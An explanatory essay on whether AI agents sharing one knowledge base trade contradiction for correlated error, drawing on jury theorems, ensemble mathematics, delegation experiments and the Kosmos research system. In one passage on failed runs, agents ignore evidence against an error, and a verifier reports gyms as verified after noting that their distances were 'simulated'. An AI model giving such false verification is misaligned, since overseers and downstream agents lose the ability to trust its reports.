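# Consistency versus correlated error when AI agents share one knowledge base

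## What agents share, and how shared errors add up

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, with its own instructions and its own context (the text it can see). Companies now run several specialised agents side by side, and these agents can easily end up holding claims that contradict each other. The usual remedy is a shared store, also called shared memory or a blackboard, which is a knowledge base that several agents read and write. Agents that take their facts from one store contradict each other less, but an error in the store reaches all of them, and there may be nobody left who can notice it. The agents' errors are then correlated, meaning that they get the same questions wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent.

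Vendors already offer products that give agents shared context. In February OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier, a platform that connects a company's data warehouses, customer records, ticketing systems and internal applications so that all its agents work from a "shared business context". In August Tencent released a test version of Team Memory, which gives a team's agents common access to chat history, code and documents. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, cites a June survey in which 57% of enterprises had traced a confidently wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent context. This supports sharing context, but Kerner also gives an argument against it, which is that a wrong fact used to make one person repeat an explanation and now affects everyone on a team that shares context.

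Researchers have mostly treated the store as an engineering problem. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four things to control: who may read an entry, which version is current, where the entry came from and how it moves between agents. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, call consistency the most pressing open challenge. In computer architecture, consistency concerns which version of an entry each reader sees. A store can be consistent in this sense and still give every agent the same false entry. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, notes that corrupt or stale entries spread from one agent to another through the store, and that separate safety checks on each agent are not enough to stop them.

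A company that sells infusion pumps might run three agents, one to answer customers, one to draft contracts and one to write the instructions for use. All three need to know whether the newest pump is approved for home use. If each agent keeps its own files, the customer agent may promise home use while the contract excludes it. If all three read one company record, they give the same answer. This shared record includes a world model, which is a structured list of the facts that a system currently treats as true, such as that the pump is approved, 400 are in stock and the warranty runs for two years. In other branches of AI, "world model" means a learned simulator.

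Now suppose whoever filled in the record copied the approval from an older pump. The three agents agree on the wrong answer, and a customer may well be the first to find out. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several supposedly redundant parts fail together. The error is a blind spot if no member of the system has the information or the disposition to detect it.

### Evidence, conclusions, specification, model

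Agents can share a record in several ways, which fail differently. The record may hold evidence, such as the regulator's letter about the pump, that each agent reads for itself. If the letter is forged or outdated, it misleads all three agents. But if one agent misreads a genuine letter, the other two don't share its mistake and can still contradict it.

If the record holds only a conclusion ("approved for home use"), that protection is gone. Whoever read the letter first may have misread it, and the others have nothing to check the entry against. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented manufacturer in which a forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory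 and the logistics agent books the trucks. Each does its own job correctly, and any of them might have caught the error by looking at the chart, but they received only the number.

Agents can also share a specification, the common statement of the task and its terms. The pump company, for example, needs one definition of "home use" that settles whether a nursing home counts. Another of Reid and colleagues' invented cases shows what can happen without a common definition. After a power cut, an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", in the engineer's sense that it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to resume normal use. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. Neither agent had a false fact, and a shared specification would probably have prevented the misunderstanding. But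 a specification can also be wrong, and then every agent answers the wrong question. Programmers who write several versions of one program from a single specification run the same risk.

Finally, the agents may run on the same underlying model. This requires no shared store or communication, and it can happen without a deliberate choice because one model for everything is cheaper to maintain. Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, that misclassify the same phrase. The system reports high confidence because all five agree. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse and distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents talk each other into an error. Separating the agents prevents conformity bias but not monoculture collapse. Using models from different companies helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.53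 between AI judges of the same model family and 0.34 between judges of different families.

The philosophical literature on group decisions calls all of these common causes. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* lists shared evidence, shared influences on how people think (a language, concepts, a method, hypotheses) and shared circumstances such as noise or heat. It warns that votes can be statistically dependent even when voters do not influence each other. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but their votes can still be correlated if they all heard the same witness.

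### Three agents judge one claim

In a simple example, three agents judge a yes/no claim, such as that the pump is approved for home use. An agent's source is wrong with probability 0.05, and a wrong source always makes the agent wrong. If the source is right, the agent still makes a mistake with probability 0.1, independently of the other agents. Each agent is therefore wrong with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145.

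If each agent has its own source, all errors are independent. All three agents are then wrong on about 0.3% of claims (0.145³). A majority vote fails on 5.7% of claims, because at least two agents are wrong. At least one agent disagrees with the others on 37% of claims.

When all three agents share one source, each is as reliable as before, but an error in the source (5%) now makes all three wrong at once. All three are also wrong when the source is right but each agent makes its own mistake (0.95 × 0.1³, about 0.1%). Unanimous error rises to 5.1%, majority error rises to 7.7%, and disagreement falls to 26%.

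That comparison understates the benefit of sharing because it assumes that the shared source is no better than the separate ones. People can improve a common record by merging files, removing outdated entries, and checking the important ones. Suppose that pooling cuts the source's error rate from 0.05 to 0.02. The majority is then wrong only 4.7% of the time, less often than with separate sources. All the agents are still wrong together 2.1% of the time, about seven times as often as with separate sources.

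The table also includes a case where one agent reads its source and the other two copy its answer, so the group shares a conclusion.

| Arrangement | All three wrong | Majority wrong | Agents disagree | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources, each wrong 5% of the time | 0.3% | 5.7% | 37% | 0.5% |
| One shared source, wrong 5% of the time | 5.1% | 7.7% | 26% | 6.9% |
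| One shared source, wrong 2% of the time | 2.1% | 4.7% | 26% | 2.9% |
| One agent reads, two copy its answer | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0% | 14.5% |

Whether the pooled source is an improvement depends on how the company handles disagreement between agents. If the sales, contracts and support agents each act on their own answers, the pooled source is better in every way the company will notice. Each agent errs less often (11.8% of the time instead of 14.5%), and the departments contradict each other less. But suppose a human expert reviews only the claims on which the agents disagree, and always settles them correctly. Then the only errors left are those that all three agents make. Out of 10,000 claims, about 30 errors get through with separate sources and about 210 with the pooled source. The expert's workload falls from about 3,700 claims to 2,600, so pooling will look like an improvement even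 though more errors get through.

When agents share a source in this model, they can disagree only if the source is right, because a wrong source makes all of them wrong. Every claim that reaches the expert is therefore one that the source had right and at least one agent misread. Disagreement can still reveal misreadings, but it can no longer reveal errors in the source.

For the majority to do as well as with separate sources, the shared source's error rate has to be just under 3%. For unanimous errors to be no more frequent than with separate sources, the rate has to fall to about 0.2%, a twenty-fifth of the original. Careful maintenance might well achieve the first target. The second is much harder to reach, and a company that measures only its majority accuracy would not know that it had missed it.

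### Condorcet's theorem and its condition

The French mathematician Condorcet (1785) gave conditions under which several judges are better than one. Suppose a group decides a yes/no question by majority vote, and each voter is right with the same probability, greater than one half, independently of the others. Then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (through the odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its reliability approaches certainty. If each voter is wrong 14.5% of the time, as above, the majority is wrong 5.7% of the time with three voters and 2.4% with five.

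The same voters do worse when they share one source. Their vote is wrong 7.7% of the time with three voters, 5.8% with five, and never less than 5% however many join, because adding agents averages out their individual slips but not errors in the source.

Dietrich and List (2004) proved this in general in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Condorcet's independence condition, they argue, requires the state of the world (whether the defendant did it) to be the latest common cause of the votes. In a real courtroom all jurors hear the same evidence, which is a later common cause. Their model therefore assumes that votes are independent only conditional on the evidence. As the jury grows, the majority verdict then converges to the best possible reading of the evidence, and the probability that it is correct converges to the probability that the evidence is not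 misleading.

The result limits how confident a court can be after a unanimous verdict. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the evidence points the right way 95% of the time, and each juror reads it correctly with probability 0.9. The probability of guilt is 94.9% after a unanimous "guilty" from three jurors and 95% after one from ten million. A court that convicts only above 95% can therefore never convict, however many jurors agree.

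Dietrich and List allow a juror to misread misleading evidence and so reach the truth by accident. The three-agent example instead assumes that a wrong source misleads every agent. Under this assumption, perfect agreement becomes a bad sign in a large group, because agents who each slip one time in ten will rarely all be right, even when the source is right. With 28 such agents sharing a source that is wrong 5% of the time, a unanimous answer is more likely to be false than true. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) mentions earlier work on this "paradox of unanimity".

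Requiring independence only after fixing all the voters' common causes partly rescues the theorem, because that assumption is much more believable. But the competence premise then fails, because voters must be better than chance under every value of those causes, including the unfavorable ones. In the example, an agent with a right source is right 90% of the time, and an agent with a wrong source is never right. *Jury Theorems* describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. In a version of the theorem that takes this tension into account, larger groups still do better, but their reliability approaches a limit below certainty, which depends on how often the shared facts are misleading.

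Independent agents should disagree often, and an outsider can measure how often they do. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet 61% of the time at least two advisers are on each side. If a panel splits less often than independence predicts, it has what they call a dissent deficit. The prediction must first allow for easy questions and for advisers of unequal skill, because both also produce agreement. The pump company can make a similar adjustment. When it moved to the pooled record, disagreement fell from 37% to 26%. Three independent agents with the new, lower error rate of 11.8% would disagree on 31% of claims, so roughly six points of the fall came from the agents becoming more accurate and about five from their dependence on one record. Separating these effects requires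 an estimate of each agent's accuracy as well as the disagreement rate, so someone has to check a sample of answers against something other than the record.

### How many votes a group is worth

A single number often summarises dependence. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two voters: 0 if their errors are independent, 1 if they always err together. The average of k independent votes has a variance k times smaller than that of a single vote. With correlated votes the covariances between pairs have to go in as well, and the variance is (1 + (k−1)r)/k times that of a single vote. The group therefore has the same statistical spread as

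k / (1 + (k−1)r)

independent voters. This is the effective number of votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to Kish (1965) and applies it to AI judges, whose average correlation of 0.39 makes nine of them worth about 2.2.

For the three agents with one shared source, two given agents are both wrong with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595. If their errors were independent, the probability would be 0.145², or 0.021. Dividing the difference by 0.145 × 0.855, the variance of a single agent's error, gives r = 0.31. The three agents therefore count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.31), or about 1.85, independent votes. Nine such agents would count as 2.6 and a hundred as 3.15. As k grows, the formula approaches a ceiling of 1/r, about 3.2. Improving the source does more than adding agents. With the pooled record, r drops to 0.15 and the ceiling doubles to about 6.6.

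*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number of agents in a bell-curve approximation to the accuracy of a majority vote. For the three agents, this gives an error of 8.5%, which is reasonably close to the exact 7.7% for so small a group. But correlation only measures how pairs of agents fail together, and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, notes that pairwise figures alone do not determine the majority accuracy of three voters. It supplies the missing information with a model in which each question has its own difficulty and the agents vote independently given that difficulty. Difficulty varies smoothly, following a beta distribution, whereas a shared source would be simply right or wrong.

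With the same individual error of 14.5% and the same correlation of 0.31, this smoother model, in which questions vary in difficulty, gives a majority error of 11.3%, compared with 7.7% for the shared source. Its unanimous error is lower, at 3.3% compared with 5.1%. An organisation that takes a majority vote would therefore do better with the shared source, while one that relies on dissent to flag errors would do better with the questions of varying difficulty. The effective number of votes is a good quick measure of redundancy in a panel, but it doesn't measure how often the whole panel will be wrong at once, since it is 1.85 in both cases.

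### Error and disagreement when the answer is a number

Many of the things agents estimate are quantities: next quarter's demand, the cost of a recall. For these there is an exact relation between error and disagreement, from Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Let several predictors each make a guess, let the group's guess be their average, and measure errors as squared distances from the truth. Then

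group error = average individual error − average disagreement,

where disagreement (they call it ambiguity) is the squared distance of each guess from the group's average.

Suppose the true value is 10 and three agents guess 8, 10 and 15. The group's guess, their average, is 11, and its squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, which average 9.67. The squared distances from 11 are 9, 1 and 16, which average 8.67. The difference between the two averages is 9.67 − 8.67 = 1, the group's squared error. The identity holds because each agent's error is the group's error plus the agent's signed distance from the group's guess, and those distances add up to zero.

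If the three agents share their estimates and all adopt the average, each one's estimate becomes 11. The average individual error drops from 9.67 to 1, and disagreement drops to zero. This helps when the agents act separately, because every department now plans with a fairly accurate number. The group's error is still 1, because the agents have no more information between them than before.

A shared mistake, by contrast, can increase the group's error without changing how much the agents disagree. If a faulty entry in the company record adds 5 to every guess, the agents answer 13, 15 and 20. The average is now 16, and the group's squared error rises from 1 to 36. Disagreement is still 8.67 because every guess moved by the same amount, so anyone who monitors the agents through their disagreement sees no change.

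Krogh and Vedelsby note that because the group's error cannot be negative, disagreement is a lower bound on the average individual error, and one can compute it without knowing the truth. Guesses of 8, 10 and 15, for example, cannot all be close to the truth. Low disagreement does not show that the guesses are accurate, since a million identical networks agree completely but hold no more information than one. "We want the networks to disagree!", they write, provided that the individual errors do not grow. A shared store lowers both the average individual error and disagreement, so the group gains only if the error falls by more.

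### A voting design with a target of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that divides a task into small actions, gives each action to five agents and accepts the answer with the most votes. When the vote is divided, the system adds more agents, up to thirteen. Its target is the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, which allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The design is a sound way to correct random errors. If each agent errs 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five errs only 0.12% of the time, and a majority of thirteen errs less often than the target allows.

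Patel and colleagues consider correlated errors in their proof. With probability r, all agents share one outcome, which is wrong with probability p, and otherwise they err independently. The system's error is r × p plus (1 − r) times the error of independent agents, so it is at least r × p. If p = 0.05, even a correlation of r = 0.001 makes this minimum 0.00005, or 50 errors per million, about fifteen times the target.

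Yet the paper gives the maximum tolerable correlation as about 0.99 for eleven agents. That figure is wrong because of an algebra error: the printed formula gives one minus the correct answer. Solved correctly for thirteen agents, the same equation allows a correlation of about 0.00005. For eleven agents it allows none, because even independent agents would make 5.8 errors per million, which is above the target. Elsewhere in the paper, Patel and colleagues list thirteen agents as the minimum. They put the correlation between models of different families at about 0.08. At that correlation, their equation gives about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the target.

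The equation is also unreliable as an upper limit, although the theorem presents it as one. For three agents with an error rate of 14.5% and a correlation of 0.31, the equation gives a maximum majority error of 8.4%, but the error reaches 11.3% in the model with smoothly varying difficulty.

Patel and colleagues report 3.4 defects per million across three business uses. But they write in an appendix that their defect figures follow directly from the binomial formula, which assumes independence, so the figures are no evidence that the agents' errors were independent. They concede that voting cannot correct systematic errors in which all agents share the same bias. Their system calls for more agents only when the votes are divided, so a unanimous wrong answer passes at the first vote, and the agents that handle the next steps receive it as one of the "verified facts".

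## Contradictions missed when agents review documents separately

Only someone who compares what two documents say can notice a contradiction between them. Suppose one agent reads in a company's accounts that revenue was $50 million, and another reads in a sales presentation that it was $45 million. Both figures look ordinary, so neither agent has a reason to doubt the one it read. A vote between the agents wouldn't help, because they are reading different documents and nobody has asked them the same question.

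Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tested how well teams of agents catch contradictions between documents. They used 11 due-diligence tasks from Harvey LAB, a collection of legal work for AI agents. In each task, the agents review a large set of files and report the red flags. The researchers picked numbers that recur throughout the files and changed them in only some folders, creating 73 conflicts, five to seven per task. The agents got the usual instructions and no warning about the changes.

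The researchers compared a single agent that read the files and wrote the report alone with two kinds of team. Under compulsory delegation, a lead agent gave each worker its own share of the documents and wrote the report from what the workers sent back, without opening any files itself. Under optional delegation, the lead could read files, create workers or do both, and the workers' assignments could overlap. Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task twice under each arrangement, at about the same cost, so each arrangement had 438 chances to catch a conflict.

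A profiler recorded the traffic between models, agents and tools, and searched it for both figures in each conflict. This showed whether an agent had read the figures, whether the workers had reported them, and whether they had reached the lead and the final report. An AI judge then assessed whether the report flagged the conflict and compared the figures correctly.

### Where the conflicts disappeared

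| Share of the 438 cases | Single agent | Optional delegation | Compulsory delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers reported both figures | – | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| Lead (or single agent) had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report contained both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

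Compulsory delegation was best for finding the conflicting figures but worst for reporting the conflict. Between them, the workers read both figures in 301 cases but reported both in only 106 of those (35.2%). Nothing more was lost between the workers' reports and the lead, so the loss occurred when the workers chose what to report. A worker that sees only its own folders can't tell that an unremarkable revenue figure contradicts one in another worker's folders.

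If only one of the two figures reaches the lead, the resulting report contains no contradiction, and readers cannot tell from it that the documents disagree. Only the lead could compare the workers' findings, and it could not open the files to check them.

The drop in detection from 16.2% to 13.2% is weak evidence by itself. It amounts to 58 catches instead of 71, all from the same 11 tasks, and detection rose slightly with Claude Haiku. The evidence is stronger that extra reading brought little or no extra detection with any of the three models. Haiku's workers read both figures in 65.8% of cases, compared with 21.2% for Haiku alone, but detection rose only from 15.8% to 17.8%.

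Using a single context does not solve the problem either. The single agent flagged fewer than a third of the pairs it had read, even though it had no handoff at which a figure could be lost.

### One worker with both figures, or two with one each

Zhang and colleagues divided the 301 cases by whether one worker had read both conflicting figures. In the 111 cases where one worker had, the team flagged 34.2% of the conflicts and the single agent flagged 22.5%. In the other 190 cases, where the two figures had gone to different workers, the team flagged only 10.0% and the single agent flagged 18.9%.

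This comparison favours the team because it includes only cases where the workers had read both figures between them, whereas the single agent may have missed one. That could explain some of the team's lead when one worker had both. When the figures were split between workers, the team caught about half as many conflicts as the single agent, even with this advantage.

The omissions explain part of the difference. Workers left out at least one figure in 73.2% of the split cases, compared with 50.5% when one worker had read both. But the lead also missed most conflicts between split figures when both reached it. Its report flagged 52 of 72 conflicts when a single worker supplied both figures, but only 6 of 35 when they came from different contributors, though the second group is small. In many cases, a worker with both figures had probably noticed the conflict and pointed it out, whereas the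 lead had to connect figures from separate reports itself.

A shared store that holds both revenue figures solves the problem of workers leaving one out, but an agent that consults it is in the same position as the lead with two separate reports. Some person or program still has to compare the entries. Psychologists have found a related weakness in human groups whose members each know different facts.

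Optional delegation caught the most conflicts, 106, which was 35 more than the single agent. The workers don't fully explain this gain, because the two GPT models hardly used them. They created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and each model's workers reported both figures in only one of 146 cases. GPT-5.6 read slightly fewer pairs than it did alone but caught 34 conflicts instead of 23, so its gain must have some other cause, possibly chance.

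Delegation probably did help Haiku, which accounts for 21 of the 35 extra catches. Haiku created workers in every run, and the share of pairs it read rose from 21.2% to 56.2%. Its lead could also read the files, but the experiment can't show how much that mattered, because compulsory delegation differed in three ways at once: the lead had to use workers, the workers had separate documents, and the lead could not read any documents. No arrangement included a shared store of facts, although workers could contribute to a common draft, so the results show what goes wrong when agents share too little but not how much a store would help.

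### Full histories or short summaries

Agent developers have argued about this since 2025. That June, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Zhang and colleagues summarise the post as arguing that agents produce conflicting work because they lack each other's context, and that they should share full traces, the complete record of what each agent has read and done.

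Yan argues that actions contain unstated decisions. Two agents writing parts of a billing program, for example, might store prices differently, one in cents and the other in dollars. Neither would mention this in a summary, because neither would treat it as a finding. jxnl.co's *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025) reports that the argument had gone further by September. Subagents should see everything the main agent saw and did, but even this is not enough if they work in parallel, because they can't see the decisions the others are making at the same moment. They may therefore choose different programming interfaces or write the same code twice.

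Anthropic took the opposite view in its June 2025 account of Claude's research feature. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company described search as a form of compression. Subagents explore different parts of a question, each in its own context window, and pass only the most important material to a lead agent. Anthropic said this worked especially well for questions that require a broad search.

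Anthropic's later guide, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (April 2026), makes a more practical argument. Every file an agent reads stays in its context window, which slows the agent down and raises the cost. A subagent can take over side tasks, such as finding out how an existing service handles logins, though the guide considers delegation worthwhile only in some situations. However, Zhang and colleagues, citing documentation from November 2026, note that subagents in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools still return summaries.

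The document experiment supports Yan's diagnosis, since most of the loss occurred where workers condensed what they had read. It also supports Anthropic's claim that workers with their own contexts cover more ground. Giving the lead less to read may help too. In the 107 cases where the lead received both figures, the team flagged 58 conflicts, while the single agent flagged 34 of the same 107. Some of this difference must come from how the cases were selected, because the single agent had not always read both figures and some workers had probably spotted the conflict already.

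If the lead had received full traces covering all 301 pairs that its workers read, and had flagged them at the single agent's rate of just under a third, it would have caught about 22% of all conflicts instead of 13%. This rough estimate is close to the result for optional delegation, but the true figure could well be lower because the lead would have had more to read than the single agent did.

Whether the main agent can safely rely on a summary depends on the task. It can use the answer to "how does this service handle logins?" without seeing the files behind it. But the importance of a revenue figure depends on what the other workers found, which the worker writing the summary doesn't know. Coding is hard to divide among agents for the same reason, though there the agents fail to pass on decisions.

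### What a central coordinator adds

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared team structures on a larger scale, testing 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The benchmarks covered finance, web browsing, office work, planning, programming and command-line tasks. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget. "Independent" agents worked alone, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, the agents debated each other. Hybrid teams did both.

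| Structure | Error amplification | Logical contradictions | Omitted context | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 12.3–18.7% | 15.8–25.2% | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 16.8% | 24.1% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | – | – | 45.2% |

The findings on contradictions and omissions are consistent with the document experiment. Agents contradict themselves less and leave out less of what they established earlier when somebody compares their work. The amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, based on the text the agents produced while working, of how much extra work came from coordination failures. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also compare the share of tasks that teams and single agents failed, and find a ratio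 of only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent teams failed 63% of tasks, centralised teams 54% and single agents 53%.

So central coordination removed most of the harm of working separately, but didn't make teams better than one agent overall. Results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents in relative terms, because one agent could study company filings while others covered the news and the effects on operations. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, centralised teams scored 50.3% lower than single agents and independent teams 70.0% lower. Teams also tended to add little where a single agent already solved more than about 45% of tasks. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models pass the 45% mark on more tasks.

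Kim and colleagues also tested whether error amplification predicts success after accounting for other features of coordination, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.658). Amplification seemed to do more damage on tasks where single agents were already strong (p = 0.022), but this effect was not significant after the paper's correction for testing many predictors. The test is not strong, because each structure has a single amplification value for all six benchmarks. The 260 combinations therefore contain only five different values, and other features of the structures change along with them.

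The independent agents' poor results are not an argument against independent judgment, because these agents never voted and nobody looked at where they disagreed. The three agents in the pump example also worked separately, but a majority vote or a human expert used their disagreements.

### A second route for the evidence

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agent systems fail, cites an experiment in which flat teams still completed 53% of tasks when messages between agents went wrong, while hierarchical teams completed about 3%. This seems to conflict with the good results of central coordination.

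The original paper resolves most of the conflict. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately delayed, deleted, shortened or altered messages in teams working on 100 tasks. In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical team, a single supervisor instructs the worker and receives its evidence. The "flat" team is the sequential team plus a direct line from the worker to the final decision-maker. The experimenters left the evidence on that line intact.

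Flat teams therefore had a spare copy of the evidence, and five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handoff of the other copy. When a message disappeared during that handoff, the success rate of flat teams was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the others. When the fault came earlier, before the worker had produced its evidence, the difference was less than one point. Some tasks also counted as solved only if the expected evidence had arrived, so a team could fail with the right answer. The 3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how hierarchies perform when their messages get through.

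On this reading, the two experiments are compatible. An orchestrator reduces errors when it compares messages from several agents, which a supervisor that depends on one message cannot do. Giving the supervisor its own access to the evidence would combine both advantages, and the lead in the document experiment had something similar when delegation was optional.

Zhou and colleagues also found that recovery failed when one fault affected every route to the evidence, so the second route helps only if the same fault does not affect it. If an agent checks another agent's summary against the store it came from, an error in the store affects both the summary and the check.

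Their results also help explain why nobody noticed the missing figures in the document experiment. Failures were always visible at once when a message about the evidence never arrived, but 76.2% of the failures caused by messages that arrived with content missing gave no immediate sign. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence because the rest was in the correct format. A worker's summary that leaves out one revenue figure is also in the correct format.

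### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Agents may not act on evidence that is shared with them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure, and lists withholding information separately from ignoring another agent's input. A shared record can help when agents withhold information, but it does much less when they ignore input they have received.

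Agents may very often ignore evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that 68 contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of those, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. An AI model classified the runs, and no human has yet checked a sample of its classifications, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The sample also includes only failed runs, so it leaves out those in which agents used such evidence and succeeded.

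Better access to evidence can still make a large difference. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that debate a question over several rounds. On questions that require facts from more than one document, a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Adding a hierarchy made the agents switch back and forth between answers less often but did not reduce failures overall. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures either. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct answer held by only a minority of the agents.

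## Kosmos, a research system built on one shared world model

The opposite arrangement, in which every specialist works from one common record, predates language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program that answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It consisted of specialist programs for sounds, syllables, words and grammar. These programs communicated by posting hypotheses on a common data structure, the blackboard, and revising the ones already there, rather than by calling each other directly.

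Each hypothesis covered a stretch of the recording and had a credibility rating and links to the hypotheses that supported it. Two hypotheses could interpret the same half-second of sound as different words, and both stayed on the board while other programs looked for evidence. The grammar program might then favour the word that fitted the words around it. Because no program had to choose between the hypotheses at the start, an early mistake could still be corrected. Later systems also kept alternatives on the board. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes a board that holds input data, partial solutions, alternatives and final solutions.

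### How a Kosmos run works

Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific released in November 2025, applies a similar idea to scientific research. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and the system works for up to 12 hours. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents the structured world model as the system's main advance. Agents that write and run code to analyse the data use this model to share information with agents that search and read the scientific literature.

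In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten of these tasks in parallel. It writes summaries of the results into the world model, then queries it to propose the next tasks. At the end it produces three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or the code that produced it. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, involving 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers in total.

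In one run, Kosmos used data on gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months to try to explain why certain neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where damage appears early in Alzheimer's disease, are more vulnerable than similar neurons elsewhere. In one analysis, it found that the gene Atp10a was more active in the vulnerable neurons. From a literature search, it learned that the gene encodes a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. In another analysis, it found that the gene's activity fell with age. It then tested whether other flippase genes made up for the loss, and found that the activity of nine of them had declined too. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons expose a fat that prompts the brain's immune cells to eat the neurons.

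The agents could build on each other's work because the summaries were in one place. But the world model also determined what they investigated. If the first analysis had been wrong about Atp10a, the literature search would still have returned a correct account of flippases, which wouldn't have revealed the mistake. An analysis agent could have found the error by repeating the comparison, but only if the system had proposed that task. A false entry in Kosmos's world model can cause wrong answers, as it does in the pump company's record, but it can also lead agents to investigate questions that weren't worth asking, even if they answer them accurately.

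### Evidence for coherence

Edison says it uses a world model because earlier systems could take only a limited number of steps before losing coherence. In the launch announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) blame the finite context of language models and say that the world model keeps a run on its objective over tens of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Coherence here means pursuing one objective and building on earlier results. Mitchener and colleagues don't report how often the agents or the reports contradicted each other.

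The Kosmos paper also doesn't report any runs without the world model. It compares Kosmos with Robin, an earlier system from the same group that wrote about a tenth as much code, but Robin differs in other ways too. The most relevant evidence comes from academic groups that assessed Kosmos's findings after 5, 10 and 20 cycles. The number of findings they considered valuable kept rising. On average, they estimated that the findings from 20 cycles would have taken them about six months, roughly twice their estimate for the first 5 cycles.

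The later cycles were therefore still useful, which suggests the agents had not lost track of the objective. But agents working independently would probably also have produced more findings as they analysed more of the dataset. Only a comparison of runs with and without the world model, at equal cost, could show how much it contributed.

Long runs also seem to become less coherent. In a study of proteins in Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles and produced reports after cycles 8 and 35. The researchers found the earlier report more cohesive. They rewrote its titles and summaries by hand, and Kosmos used these to write the final report from all 35 cycles. Rodriques and Hinks say that Kosmos is more likely to follow spurious correlations in longer runs, and expect that a long enough run might eventually lose value. The shared record could contribute to this, since later tasks can build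 on a spurious correlation once it is stored, but nobody has tested this explanation.

### The accuracy test

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. The scientists repeated analyses on the original data and searched the literature themselves, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The paper gives only percentages, but these are enough to work out the counts.

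| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The launch announcement says that 79.4% of Kosmos's "conclusions" are accurate. That description is generous, because the synthesis statements most resemble conclusions.

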